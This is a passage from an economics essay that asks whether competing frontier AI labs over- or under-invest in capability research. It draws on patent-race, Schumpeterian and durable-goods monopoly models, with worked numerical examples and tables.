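The firm data end in 2015, before any company sold access to a large language model, but one finding suggests that spillovers from labs are larger than usual. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms bring lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use their discoveries. Frontier labs have big budgets and work on much the same technology, so each lab's findings should be useful to several others.

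However, other labs can't use a new training method until they learn about it, and a lab can keep its methods secret, whereas a patent describes an invention publicly. If secrecy only delays the spread of knowledge, the loss may be modest. Under Jones and Summers's method, a delay of *D* years multiplies the benefit by e^(−0.05*D*), so a one-year delay reduces it by 5 percent and a three-year delay by 14 percent. But if a training method goes out of date within a year, keeping it secret for that year can prevent most of the benefit to other labs.

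Duplication is a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the leading labs have developed the main ways of improving models at almost the same time. Knowledge may spread quickly between labs, which would support the case for more research, or the labs may keep paying separately to discover the same things.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) models an economy with duplication, profits taken from earlier innovators, and both leaks. Without taxes or subsidies, the economy almost always does too little research, mainly because innovators can't collect the full value of their products. It does too much only when duplication is extremely strong and interest rates are also very high.

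The $5 estimate is an average over all research, and the next dollar may bring less. If progress in a given year rises in proportion to the amount of research, the next dollar also brings $5. If progress is proportional to research raised to the power *λ*, the next dollar brings *λ* times $5, so it breaks even when *λ* is 0.2. At that value, doubling research would speed up that year's progress by only 15 percent. *λ* could conceivably be that low for a handful of labs running similar experiments in secret, though nobody has measured it.

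Another reason for caution is that most users may need something other than a better model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to spot fraud. Existing models can do much of the analysis, but officials must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. They also note that the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 to put hospital records on computers, and that more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling in those records. If organisations adapt this slowly, the next improvement in capability will bring less at first than the general estimates suggest, and society might gain more from spending the money on putting existing models to use. The argument is weakest for coding, where users have benefited quickly from better models, and for scientific research, where a more capable model might solve problems that earlier ones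 could not.

Estimates for AI also can't rely on the stock market as studies of ordinary firms do. In the decade around the dot-com boom, the apparent benefit of other firms' research to a company's market value was 48 percent larger than usual. Lucking and colleagues found that the benefit to productivity changed much less, and attributed the increase in market value to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy firms.

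All these estimates describe an economy in which research has not yet caused a catastrophe. Suppose labs spend an extra $10 billion on capability research and society gets back $5 for each dollar, for a net gain of $40 billion. World output is about $128 trillion a year, going by the figures in Narayanan and Kapur's essay. If the extra research added about a 1 in 3,200 chance of a disaster that cost a year of world output, the expected loss would cancel the gain. Studies of past R&D could not detect a risk that small.

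## Does competition between labs cause too much research?

Rivalry can make research like Project B profitable, because a lab earns part of its reward by beating a rival that was about to offer the same thing. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it earns anything.

### Racing for the same discovery

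Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and a bigger budget gives it a higher chance of success at every later moment. A firm's chance of having won by time *t* is

(*h* ÷ *H*) × (1 − e^(−*Ht*)),

where *h* is the firm's own success rate and *H* is the total for all firms. The part with the exponential is the chance that somebody has succeeded by then, which is what matters to society. The fraction *h* ÷ *H* only decides who gets the prize.

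Suppose two labs are racing, each with a success rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 63 percent, so each has a 32 percent chance of having won by then. If one lab doubles its rate, its own chance rises to 52 percent. Of the 20 extra points, about 14 come from a higher chance that somebody succeeds within the year, and 6 from a lower chance that the rival wins. In the long run, though, one of the labs would have succeeded anyway. The faster lab's eventual chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent, the rival's falls by the same amount, and society gains only a shorter average wait, which drops from a year to eight months.

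The faster lab has no reason to consider its rival's loss. This is why Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each spends more on research than would be best for society. The calculation ignores any difference between the prize and the invention's value to society, so it shows only that firms do more research than would maximize their joint profit.

Loury also found that too many firms can join the race. To see why, suppose a discovery is worth 100, an attempt costs 20, and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success. If several labs succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

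| Labs in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value added by the last lab | Expected earnings of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 | 19.4 |

Only two attempts are worth their cost, but four labs join because each can still expect to earn more than the 20 it spends. The conclusion changes if users gain a lot that the winner can't charge for. If the discovery is worth 400 to society in total and the prize is still 100, the fourth attempt adds 25, so four labs is the right number.

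A second attempt is useful here because it can succeed when the first fails. If both labs try the same method, and it works either for both or for neither, the second attempt adds nothing. Two labs would still join, since each would expect to earn 25.

Nobody has measured how much of the frontier labs' work duplicates what other labs are doing, but the share could be large. Most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and labs can keep the results secret. If five labs had to discover all the same things separately, four-fifths of their spending on experiments would be duplication. The true share must be lower, because labs also try different ideas and learn from one another's releases. But Narayanan and Kapur observe that labs reached the main advances at almost the same time, so if one lab had dropped out, users might have waited only a little longer for them.

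### Does a lab spend more when it has more rivals?

In Loury's model, each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, because it pays up front and its chance of winning falls. The invention still arrives sooner, since more firms are looking for it. *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and reversed the result for each firm's spending. In this version, firms pay most of the cost as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Extra rivals make a firm less likely to win, but they also shorten the race and so reduce its expected cost, and each firm responds by spending faster. Firms overspend in both models.

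Frontier labs fall somewhere between the two models. They commit to chips years ahead, as in Loury's model, but can move those chips to another project as soon as a rival succeeds.

Competition after the race also affects how much research firms do. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in their review *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace one important argument to Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980). If customers see little difference between products, firms will cut prices hard once they are in the market. Fewer firms will then pay the cost of entering the market, so total research can fall. Griffith and Van Reenen add that such models still tend to have too many entrants, because each newcomer counts the customers it takes from others as a gain.

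Real races rarely leave the loser with nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) allows for this by giving the loser a smaller payoff than the winner when patents protect the winner imperfectly. A firm is then racing for the difference between the two payoffs. If the first lab to reach some capability earns 100 and the second earns 60, a lab has only 40 to gain by coming first.

### Replacing a product that already works

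A patent race ends with a single invention, but AI labs keep replacing their models. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of this kind of growth, each innovator improves on the best existing product and takes over its market until someone else does the same.

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2014) work through a simple version of this question in *The Schumpeterian Model*. The innovator earns profit on the whole new product, including the part that the old product already provided, which encourages too much research. But it collects only some of the product's value because it can't charge every user the full amount, and this encourages too little research.

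If the seller charges twice its production cost, the innovator's profit is a quarter of the product's potential value. Suppose the old product was worth 100 and the new one is worth 120. The innovator earns 30, but society gains only 20, so there is too much research. If the new product is worth 200, the innovator earns 50 and society gains 100, so there is too little. The threshold is an improvement of one-third. This calculation leaves out the help that each innovation gives to later innovators, and including it would lower the threshold.

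On this reasoning, research on a modest upgrade that wins over a rival's customers is more likely to be excessive than research on a large leap in capability. The one-third figure shouldn't be taken literally for AI, because it assumes that the newest product takes the entire market and that its seller can charge a particular markup.

Firms can also use research to take many customers from rivals without total research being excessive. In the data from Lucking and colleagues, most of a firm's return on extra research came at its rivals' expense, but the social return was still about four times the firm's own return. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that in most studies the benefits of shared knowledge outweigh the losses to rivals.

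### A contest between labs

A contest makes it easier to see how the two forces add up. Suppose several labs divide a profit pool of 100 in proportion to what each spends on research. A lab that spends *x*, when all labs together spend *X*, receives 100*x* ÷ *X*. One more unit of spending raises this by 100(*X* − *x*) ÷ *X*², and the lab keeps going until that equals 1, the cost of the unit. If there are *n* identical labs, each ends up spending

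100(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*².

Two labs spend 25 each. If one spends another unit, it gains almost exactly 1 and its rival loses the same amount, because the pool they compete for does not grow. For the two labs together, all the spending is wasteful, and they would be better off if they agreed to stop.

Users may disagree about how useful research is. Let its total value be *a* ln(1 + *X*/10), where *X* is the amount of research and a higher *a* means that research is more useful to everyone. The best amount is where one more unit adds exactly 1 to this value, which happens at *X* = *a* − 10. That is 30 when *a* is 40, and 110 when *a* is 120.

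| Number of labs | Total research | Labs' combined profit | Value minus cost when *a* = 40 | Value minus cost when *a* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 21.7 | 165.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 14.8 | 177.8 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 10.6 | 181.8 |

The labs' spending and profits are the same whether *a* is 40 or 120. At 40, even two labs do too much research, and each additional lab makes things worse. At 120, four labs do too little and a fifth would help, but no number of labs would be enough, because total spending never exceeds the prize of 100.

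A fixed pool is a strong assumption for an industry growing as quickly as AI. Suppose each unit of research adds half a unit to the pool. The labs' total spending then doubles, to 100 with two labs and 133 with three. When *a* is 120, two labs now do slightly too little research and three do slightly too much. Market growth therefore makes research more attractive to the labs, but it doesn't ensure that they do the right amount.

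### Would a single lab do less?

A single lab in this contest would do no research, since it would get the whole fixed pool anyway. A real monopolist has some incentive to improve its model, because customers may pay more for a better one. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow explained why that incentive could still be weak.

A firm that already profits from a product has less to gain from replacing it than a newcomer does, which is known as the replacement effect. Suppose a leading lab earns 60 from its current model and would earn 100 from a better one. The lab would gain only 40 from the better model, while a newcomer with no existing sales would gain the full 100 if it could take over the market.

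Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the leader also has more to lose. Suppose only one firm can have the improvement, and it is modest enough that the old model can still compete with the new one. The leader earns 100 if it keeps its monopoly, but if the newcomer gets the improvement, the leader earns 30 and the newcomer earns 45. If the leader expects the newcomer to get the improvement otherwise, it would pay up to 70 for it, while the newcomer would pay only 45. The leader wins the bidding because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms together.

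Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 by treating the date of success as uncertain. Until someone succeeds, the leader keeps collecting its existing profit, and its own research ends that period. In the example, let *q* be the chance that the newcomer would get the improvement if the leader did not. The improvement is then worth 40(1 − *q*) + 70*q*, or 40 + 30*q*, to the leader. This exceeds the newcomer's 45 whenever *q* is above one-sixth.

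If the improvement is instead so large that it makes the old model worthless, the newcomer would gain 100 and the leader would gain 40 + 60*q*, which is less than 100 unless the newcomer is certain to succeed. So an established leader may work hard to block a modest improvement by others but put less effort than a challenger into a radical one.

British data give some support to the idea that leaders have more to protect. Griffith and Van Reenen describe work they did with Richard Blundell in the 1990s, using expert surveys that identified more than 4,000 important innovations in Britain since the Second World War. Within an industry, firms with a larger market share innovated more and gained more stock market value from each innovation than smaller rivals did. But they also found that more competitive industries produced more innovations overall.

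Several labs are close behind the leader, so *q* is probably high for most improvements to AI models. The replacement effect should then be weak, and the leader has a strong incentive to hurry. The replacement effect would matter much more if the leading labs merged or if one of them got years ahead.

Antitrust cases give mixed evidence on how competition affects innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a 2020 study by Watzinger and colleagues that found a substantial increase in innovation after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. They also cite a 2020 study by Kang of every price-fixing cartel that the United States had prosecuted, which found that firms innovated more while the cartels were operating. Kang attributes this mainly to the firms having more money to spend on research. Money from a cartel could make a difference to a lab that depends on outside investors,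 but probably much less to Google or Meta.

### The inverted U

In 2005, Aghion, Bloom, Blundell, Griffith and Howitt proposed a model to reconcile these results, in which competition first increases innovation and then reduces it. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. The gap can't grow, because the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology when the leader advances.

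When the firms are level, stronger competition reduces their current profits more than it reduces the profits they would earn with a lead, so they innovate to escape it. For a firm that has fallen behind, stronger competition mainly reduces the profit it could expect after catching up, so it tries less hard to catch up.

Which effect dominates depends on how many industries are in each state. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to break away, so most industries stay level and more competition increases innovation. When competition is already intense, level firms quickly break away and followers struggle to catch up, so most industries have a follower that more competition would discourage from innovating.

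The five economists tested this on British companies. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how close prices were to costs. Innovation rose as margins fell from about 13 percent to about 5 percent, then declined as margins shrank further. Because patents might affect margins, the economists also used changes that came from government policy: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the creation of the European single market, and the outcomes of monopoly and merger investigations. The curve remained, and was steeper in industries where firms had similar technology, as the model predicts.

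Later studies have been less tidy:

| Study | Data | Relationship between competition and innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and co-authors, 2005 | Britain | Rises, then falls |
| Correa, 2012 | The 2005 study's model, re-examined | Positive before 1982, none afterwards |
| Hashmi, 2013 | United States | Negative |
| Beneito and co-authors, 2017 | Spain | Positive |

Hashmi suggests that American firms may have been further apart in technology than British ones, which would make discouragement more common, but says differences in the data could also explain the result. The Spanish study adds the threat of bankruptcy, which can push even a weak firm to innovate. Correa argues that the original curve came from a badly specified model. Other researchers have found an inverted U in France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has held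 up reasonably well, and that on average more competition goes with more innovation. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so their judgment is not fully independent.

Margins may also be a poor measure of competition. *Optimal market design* (Boone and Goeree, 2010) reproduces the finding that innovation is higher where margins are lower, but shows that markets with lower margins are not necessarily more competitive.

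Anthropic's accounts show that this problem is serious for AI. Before research costs, its margin was 66 percent in the first half of 2026, five times the margins at the uncompetitive end of the British curve. After research and all other operating costs, it made a small loss over the first nine months of the year, which would put it at the competitive end. Because the result depends on which costs are counted, the British curve can't show where frontier labs belong.

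The reasoning behind the curve is easier to apply. The leading labs have similar models, so each has a strong incentive to escape competition by getting ahead, and stronger competition should lead them to do more research. A lab that has fallen well behind may be more inclined to give up. But even a perfectly measured curve would only predict how much research labs do, not whether the last dollar of it was worth spending.

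### Running to stay in place

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model an AI industry in which labs have to keep investing just to hold their position. Four labs sell access to their models, and customers choose based on price and capability. If prices are equal, a lab's market share is proportional to its capability raised to the power *θ*, which Zhang and Zhang set at 2.5. A lab whose model is 10 percent more capable than its three rivals' then gets about 30 percent of the market instead of 25 percent.

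When rivals improve their models, a lab that doesn't improve its own loses customers. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect and describe the loss as depreciation. Unlike a worn-out machine, the old model still works as well as before, and much of the profit it no longer earns goes to rivals. Fast depreciation of this kind is therefore a sign of business stealing, although users may gain from the better models that caused it.

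The size of the effect is much less certain, because Zhang and Zhang's results come from a simulation with assumed values, and some of the figures conflict. They report that a lab that stops all research loses market share at 23 percent a year, which would take it from 25 percent to about 12.5 percent in three years, but they also report that its share falls to almost nothing within that time. Their formula, meanwhile, implies that the lab's model should lose value at about 37 percent a year.

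In another run, one lab raises its research effort by half and captures nearly the whole market within five years because the other three do not respond. Real labs would presumably increase their spending long before they lost all their customers. The simulation also assumes that the general state of the technology advances by 10 percent a year whatever the labs spend, so part of the labs' need to keep investing comes from this assumption.

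*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) finds that competition can instead make extra capability less profitable. The paper is mainly about AI and renewable energy, but one version of its analysis has two developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. They have to share the market, and their revenue grows more slowly when both improve, which holds back expansion if the market is moderately sized. If the market is large enough, above $170.5 billion in one of their cases, both developers push to the frontier anyway. Gui and Dai consider a market of that size plausible because American AI investment reached about $286 billion in 2025. However, investment does not measure how much customers will pay.

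The pricing formulas in Gui and Dai's model also let us calculate separately what a lab gains by improving alone and what it gains when its rival keeps up. Suppose the keenest customer values the best model at 100, other customers' valuations are spread evenly down to zero, and the leader then improves its model by 10 percent.

| Competition | Leader's revenue before | Leader's revenue after | Gain |
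|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 25.0 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Rival's model stays at 50 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 2.8 |
| Rival's model improves from 50 to 55 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Rival's model stays at 90 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Rival's model improves from 90 to 99 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

A leader with a close rival earns far less than a monopolist but gains more by pulling ahead. If the rival improves at the same rate, almost all of that gain disappears. Both labs can therefore have reason to keep investing even though their combined profits would be higher if both slowed down. Customers receive much of the lost revenue through lower prices, so this alone doesn't show that the labs do too much research.

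A lab that is behind can lose revenue by partly catching up. With a model at 90 against the leader's 100, it earns 0.9. If it improves to 95, its revenue falls to 0.5, because the two products become more alike and prices drop. If it jumps to 110 and takes the lead, it earns 4.2. The lab would therefore do best to attempt a leap or save its money, and small steps towards the leader would be its worst choice.

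### Does the best model take most of the market?

Many of these predictions depend on how much a lab gains by being slightly better. The earlier contest assumed that a lab with twice the research budget of its rival gets twice the revenue. Suppose instead that revenue is divided in proportion to research raised to the power *r*. When *r* is high, a small lead brings in most of the pool. For two labs, total research becomes 50*r*:

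| How strongly research affects market share | Total research by two labs | If the best amount is 30 | If the best amount is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 25 | Slightly too little | Far too little |
| *r* = 1 | 50 | Too much | Too little |
| *r* = 2 | 100 | Far too much | Slightly too little |

At *r* = 2, the labs' combined spending equals the entire profit they are competing for. The case for excessive research is therefore much stronger in a market where the winner takes most of the revenue. The simple patent race and Aghion and Howitt's model both assume such a market, and Reinganum's result requires something close to it. Wasteful duplication can occur even when labs share customers equally, because they can still repeat each other's experiments. The incentive to escape competition exists whenever a lead is profitable.

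Zhang and Zhang also study whether one lab could come to dominate the market. A lab with more users collects more feedback, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users. The outcome of their simulation depends on the ratio of the strength of this feedback to the speed at which the data go out of date. Small leads fade if the ratio is below about 1.5, but one lab eventually takes over if it is higher. They assume a baseline of 1.2, and no measurement shows whether real labs are above or below the threshold. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that business customers usually forbid labs to train on their data, which suggests a weaker effect, except perhaps in coding.

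So far the market has not gone to one lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew too quickly in 2025 for either to have relied only on taking customers from the other. Customers also do not seem to leave all at once when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue kept rising in the third quarter of 2026 even though, by Mowshowitz's account, its models had lost ground to rivals' models.

Customers paid a high price for Claude Opus 4.6 even though a Chinese alternative was much cheaper, which suggests that a lead is still valuable. A lab can therefore lose a lot by falling behind, even in a market with room for several sellers. As software that sends each request to the most suitable provider becomes more common, customers may respond more quickly to small differences, which would raise *r*.

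Even revenue from customers who are new to AI can involve business stealing. Companies may have started using AI because models in general had become good enough, then chosen a supplier based on the most recent release. In that case, a lab that skipped one upgrade could have lost billions of dollars to a rival while total spending on AI hardly changed.

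## Does a single seller of a lasting product improve it too fast or too slowly?

A lab with no rivals might still have to compete with its own old models. Economists call a product a durable good if it stays useful after purchase, as a car or a downloaded program does. Customers who own one don't have to buy the next version, which limits what the seller can charge and changes how much the seller gains from improving the product.

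### Why a monopolist competes with itself

In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell some of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But after the first sales, the owner could make more money by selling some of the remaining land for less. Buyers expect this, so they refuse to pay the high price.

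Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) reduced the argument to two periods, and the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work through a version that is easy to put into dollars. Suppose a firm makes a machine that costs nothing to produce and lasts two years. It has 100 potential customers, who value a year's use at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. The interest rate is zero.

Suppose the firm tries to sell 50 machines in the first year at $100 each, which is $50 for each year of use. In the second year, the 50 customers who value the machine least still don't have one. The firm's best price for them is $25, and 25 of them buy. But someone who values the machine at $60 a year gains $20 by buying in the first year and would have gained $35 by waiting. So the firm can't sell 50 machines at $100 unless customers believe that the price will stay high.

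The seller can earn at most $4,500 by selling the machines, charging $90 in the first year, when 40 people buy, and $30 in the second, when another 30 buy. If it rents them out instead, it can charge 50 customers $50 each year and earn $5,000 over the two years.

Renting works because the firm still owns the old machines. A firm that had sold 50 machines could earn an extra $625 by selling 25 more at $25, and only the existing owners would lose from the fall in value. A firm that rents would have to charge $25 for all 75 machines, and its income for the year would drop from $2,500 to $1,875. It therefore gains nothing by cutting the price, and customers have no reason to wait.

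Coase argued that a seller of a lasting product who can change the price at any time loses all its market power. Buyers will wait for even a small cut if it is coming soon, so the price falls almost at once to the cost of production. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, thinks this rarely happens, because firms can often promise future prices in a contract or build a reputation for not cutting them.

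The argument also holds only if there are many small customers. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) showed that Coase's conclusion and the advantage of renting both fail when the number of buyers is finite. Suppose there are only two customers, who value a year's use at $100 and $40. A firm that rents earns most by charging $100 a year and serving only the first customer, for a total of $200 over two years. A firm that sells can charge that customer $200 in the first year and then sell to the other for $40. The first customer gains nothing by waiting, because the firm will not drop its price to $40 until that customer has bought. A lab that sold to a few very large companies might be closer to this case.

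When a monopolist loses profit because it has to sell its machines instead of renting them, everyone else can benefit. In the example with 100 customers, the machines provide $7,750 of total value if the firm sells and $7,500 if it rents, because selling puts machines in more people's hands in the second year. But a firm that has to sell may protect its profit in a wasteful way. Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) gives an example in which the firm makes machines that wear out sooner, although lasting ones would cost no more, so that fewer old machines remain to compete with new ones. Compared with renting, profit falls from $4,050 to $3,725 and customers' gains rise from $2,025 to $2,312.50, so the combined total falls by $37.50. Bulow warned that antitrust policies that made companies such as IBM sell their equipment as well as rent it could harm society for this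 reason.

### When the product improves

Waldman believes Coase's problem is much more likely to arise with research and new products than with prices. A firm can promise in a contract not to cut its price, but it is hard to write a contract that limits how much the firm improves its product.

Waldman (1996), in *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision*, studied a monopolist whose research improves its future products and so lowers the value of those it has already sold. Customers who have already paid bear that loss, so the firm ignores it when deciding how much research to do. Because customers expect this and pay less from the start, the firm does more research than would maximise its total profit.

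For example, suppose a camera costs a firm $35 to make, and no camera is of any use after the second year. A year's use is worth $100 to a professional and $30 to a hobbyist, so making a new camera for a hobbyist doesn't pay. If no better model is coming, a professional will pay $200 for two years' use.

In the second year, the firm can develop a camera that is worth $150 to a professional, at a research cost of $20 per customer. Professionals who buy it can sell their old cameras to hobbyists for $30. The improvement is worth $50 to them, so they will pay up to $80 for the new camera. After production and research costs, the firm makes $25 per customer, so it develops the camera.

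But professionals in the first year know that their cameras will fetch only $30 in the second year, instead of the $100 they would have been worth without the launch. They therefore pay $130 instead of $200. The firm gives up $70 on the first sale to make $25 on the second, so it would have been better off if it could have committed not to launch. A promise alone would not help, because the firm has no reason to keep it after selling the first cameras.

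If the firm rented out its cameras, it would keep the old model, because an old camera earns $100 in the second year. Replacing it would bring in at most $95 after costs, even if the firm withdrew the old cameras so that professionals had to pay the full $150 for the new one.

The launch is good for society, however. A professional gets a camera worth $50 more, a hobbyist gets an old one worth $30, and the total cost is $55. Waldman's benchmark is the profit the firm could make if it could commit in advance. The camera maker does too much research by that standard, but doing less would leave society worse off overall.

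### Too fast for the firm and too slow for society

*Product Innovation by a Durable-Good Monopoly* (Fishman and Rob, 2000) finds that a monopolist introduces new models more slowly than is socially optimal. In the paper, the firm launches successively better models, and each launch has a fixed cost. The longer the firm waits between launches, the more scientific knowledge it can use and the bigger the improvement.

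A companion paper, Fishman and Rob's *Product Durability and Innovations* (1997), gives the price that customers will pay. If the new model is worth *g* a year more than the old one, the next model will arrive in *t* years and the interest rate is *r*, they will pay

*g* × (1 − e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *r*.

This is the value today of receiving *g* a year until the next launch. Customers won't pay for any benefit after that, because someone who skips this model can buy the next one at the same price as everybody else. But every later model builds on the improvement, so it is worth *g* ÷ *r* to society. With an interest rate of 10 percent and a new model every year and a half, the firm collects only 14 percent of that.

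Suppose that after *t* years the firm can offer an improvement worth 100(1 − e^(−*t*/2)) million dollars a year to its customers, and that each launch costs $200 million. The table compares three launch schedules. Profit and benefit are today's value of all future launches, after costs, in millions of dollars.

| Schedule | Years between models | Revenue from each model | Seller's profit | Benefit to everyone |
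|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1.5 | 74 | A loss | 2,024 |
| Chosen by a lone seller | 3.9 | 274 | 158 | 1,388 |
| Chosen by a lone seller that can commit in advance | 6.9 | 482 | 284 | 775 |

The seller would lose money on each model if it followed the launch schedule that is best for society. Each model would create $529 million of lasting value and cost $200 million to launch, but customers would pay only $74 million for it.

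Waldman's result and Fishman and Rob's can therefore both be true of the same firm. The seller in the table launches a new model every 3.9 years. It would earn more if it could promise to wait 6.9 years, because customers pay more for a model that will stay the newest for longer. But once they have paid, it gains by launching early. Even so, everyone else would be better off if it launched much more often than every 3.9 years.

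Fishman and Rob found several ways for the monopolist to both reach the social optimum and raise its profit. If it rents, customers have no old model to fall back on, so they pay for everything the product does, not just the latest improvement. In the example, if the firm launched every 1.5 years, each new model would permanently raise the annual rent by $53 million. Selling products that stop working when the next model arrives has the same effect. The firm can also offer discounts to repeat customers. Someone who skips a model then has to pay more for the next one, so customers are willing to pay now for benefits that last beyond the next launch.

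These remedies work so well because all the customers in Fishman and Rob's model value the product equally. The monopolist can charge each customer the full value, so the choice that is best for society also earns it the most profit. With renting, it would collect the whole $2,024 million and its customers would gain nothing. The camera maker's customers value cameras differently, and some who would never buy a new camera would use an old one. By renting, the company can keep old cameras from hobbyists so that professionals pay more. Renting therefore speeds up a worthwhile launch in Fishman and Rob's model but prevents one in the camera example.

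### When customers need compatible versions

In the late 1990s, some people complained that Microsoft was forcing them to buy new versions of Word, because they could not open files from colleagues who had the latest one. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) showed how a monopolist could end up releasing an upgrade that left both the firm and society worse off.

Suppose 60 people own a program and 40 new customers are about to arrive. The firm can produce a new version at no cost. The new version is worth $5 more to each user than the old one, but the 60 existing users would each spend $10 worth of time learning it. Each user also gains 20 cents for each person whose files they can open. The new version opens all files, but the old version can't open files made with the new one.

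If everybody used the new version, the improvement would be worth $500 and learning to use it would cost $600, so it would be better not to release the new version. But after the first 60 customers have paid, the firm can charge newcomers $5 more for it. Existing users would then lose $8 each because they couldn't open the newcomers' files. Upgrading would therefore be worth $13 to each of them, and the firm can charge them the $3 left after the $10 cost of learning.

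The firm collects $380 from the upgrade. But the upgrade leaves each of the first 60 customers $8 worse off, so each would have paid $8 less for the original product. The firm therefore loses $480 on the original, and its total profit falls by $100, which is also the loss to society.

*Innovation and the Durable Goods Monopolist* suggests that a software firm could curb its incentive to release versions too often by promising customers free upgrades. This would not solve the problem Ellison and Fudenberg describe, because there the main burden of upgrading is the time people spend learning the new version.

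Renting would not always solve the problem either. Ellison and Fudenberg also modelled a monopolist that could commit to rental prices and whose customers valued the product differently. When more customers upgrade, those who keep the basic version can exchange files with fewer users. The firm takes this loss into account only through the price that the least keen customer will pay for the basic version. If that customer cares less about compatibility than most users do, the firm underestimates the harm. Banning the upgrade can then make people better off, especially if few customers would have chosen it.

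Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can also reduce research. Hahn and Kim (2015), in *R&D Investment, Planned Obsolescence, and Network Effects*, found that when these effects are strong, a durable-goods monopolist invests too little in a new product compared with what it would choose if it could commit in advance. Waldman used the same kind of benchmark and found the opposite. If the firm can also spend money to strengthen the network effects, it spends too little on that as well, and its research on new products falls further.

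*Another Perspective on Planned obsolescence* considers customers who benefit from other users only after a delay, so each would rather let others switch first. A monopolist safe from copiers can overcome this reluctance with its pricing and still replace products too early. If copiers will soon bring the price down, customers have another reason to wait, and new versions may spread too slowly. Slow adoption of this kind is most likely when network effects are strong and the new version is a big improvement.

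Compatibility is probably less of a problem for AI models than it was for word processors, since people with an old model can usually read text or code that a newer one produced. The work of switching seems more relevant, because a company that has built software around one model may have to test it again with the next.

### What this means for a single AI lab

A lab that offers only hosted access is renting out its model, so it bears the loss itself if a new model reduces income from the old one. It doesn't face Coase's pricing problem, and it isn't tempted to do more research than is good for its profit.

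By Fishman and Rob's reasoning, the lab would also choose the best pace for society if its customers all valued the model equally and no rival could launch first. If some customers valued the model more than others, the lab would probably improve it somewhat too slowly. In the earlier pricing example, a lab with no rival earned 10 percent more when its model became 10 percent better. If it had 100 customers who valued a year's use at anything from $0 to $100, it would earn an extra $250 a year, ignoring the cost of running the model, and its customers would gain another $125. The lab would keep only two-thirds of the benefit, so it would turn down some improvements worth making.

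The replacement effect applies here too. A newcomer with the same improvement would earn about $420 a year competing with the lab's old model. In *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, Moresi and Schwartz (2023) found that a monopolist never gains more from adding a better product than such a newcomer would.

Now suppose the lab publishes each model's weights two years after launch. Everyone can use the previous model for free, so customers will pay only for the improvement, which is worth between $0 and $10 a year to them. The lab charges $5 and half of them pay, which brings in $250 a year. The improvement earned the same amount when the lab kept its weights private, but now the income stops after two years.

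| | Weights stay private | Weights released after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's extra income each year | $250, indefinitely | $250, for two years |
| Value of that income today, at 10 percent interest | $2,500 | About $450 |
| Value today of the improvement to everyone, the lab included | $3,750 | About $4,770 |

The improvement is worth more to society when the lab releases the weights, because everyone can use it free after two years, but the lab then has much less reason to produce it. If the research cost $1,000, a lab that kept its weights private would do it, but one that released them would need another reason.

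A lab could also sell its weights for a one-time fee. It would then resemble Fishman and Rob's lone seller, which launched new models less than half as often as would be best. The lab couldn't use most of the remedies, because it couldn't rent out weights that customers already have or make those weights stop working. It could still offer discounts to earlier buyers, but these would be less useful if those buyers had passed the weights on.

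The threat of a newcomer would not necessarily make the lab improve its model faster. *Entry Deterrence in Durable-Goods Monopoly* finds that a firm can sometimes use low prices to keep out a competitor with a better product, and that it may then invest too little in innovation. A lab could sell its weights so cheaply that most potential customers would already own a good enough model and few would pay a newcomer for a better one.

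## What happens when rivals rent out products that keep improving?

A lone firm that rents out its product launches new models at the best pace for society, as long as all its customers are alike. But in a paper revised in 2001, Fishman and Rob found that two competing firms that rent launch new models too often. Society would be better off if the firms sold them instead. Frontier labs compete mainly by renting out hosted models, so this could be a reason to expect too much capability research, though the result's assumptions only partly fit AI labs.

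### How often rivals launch

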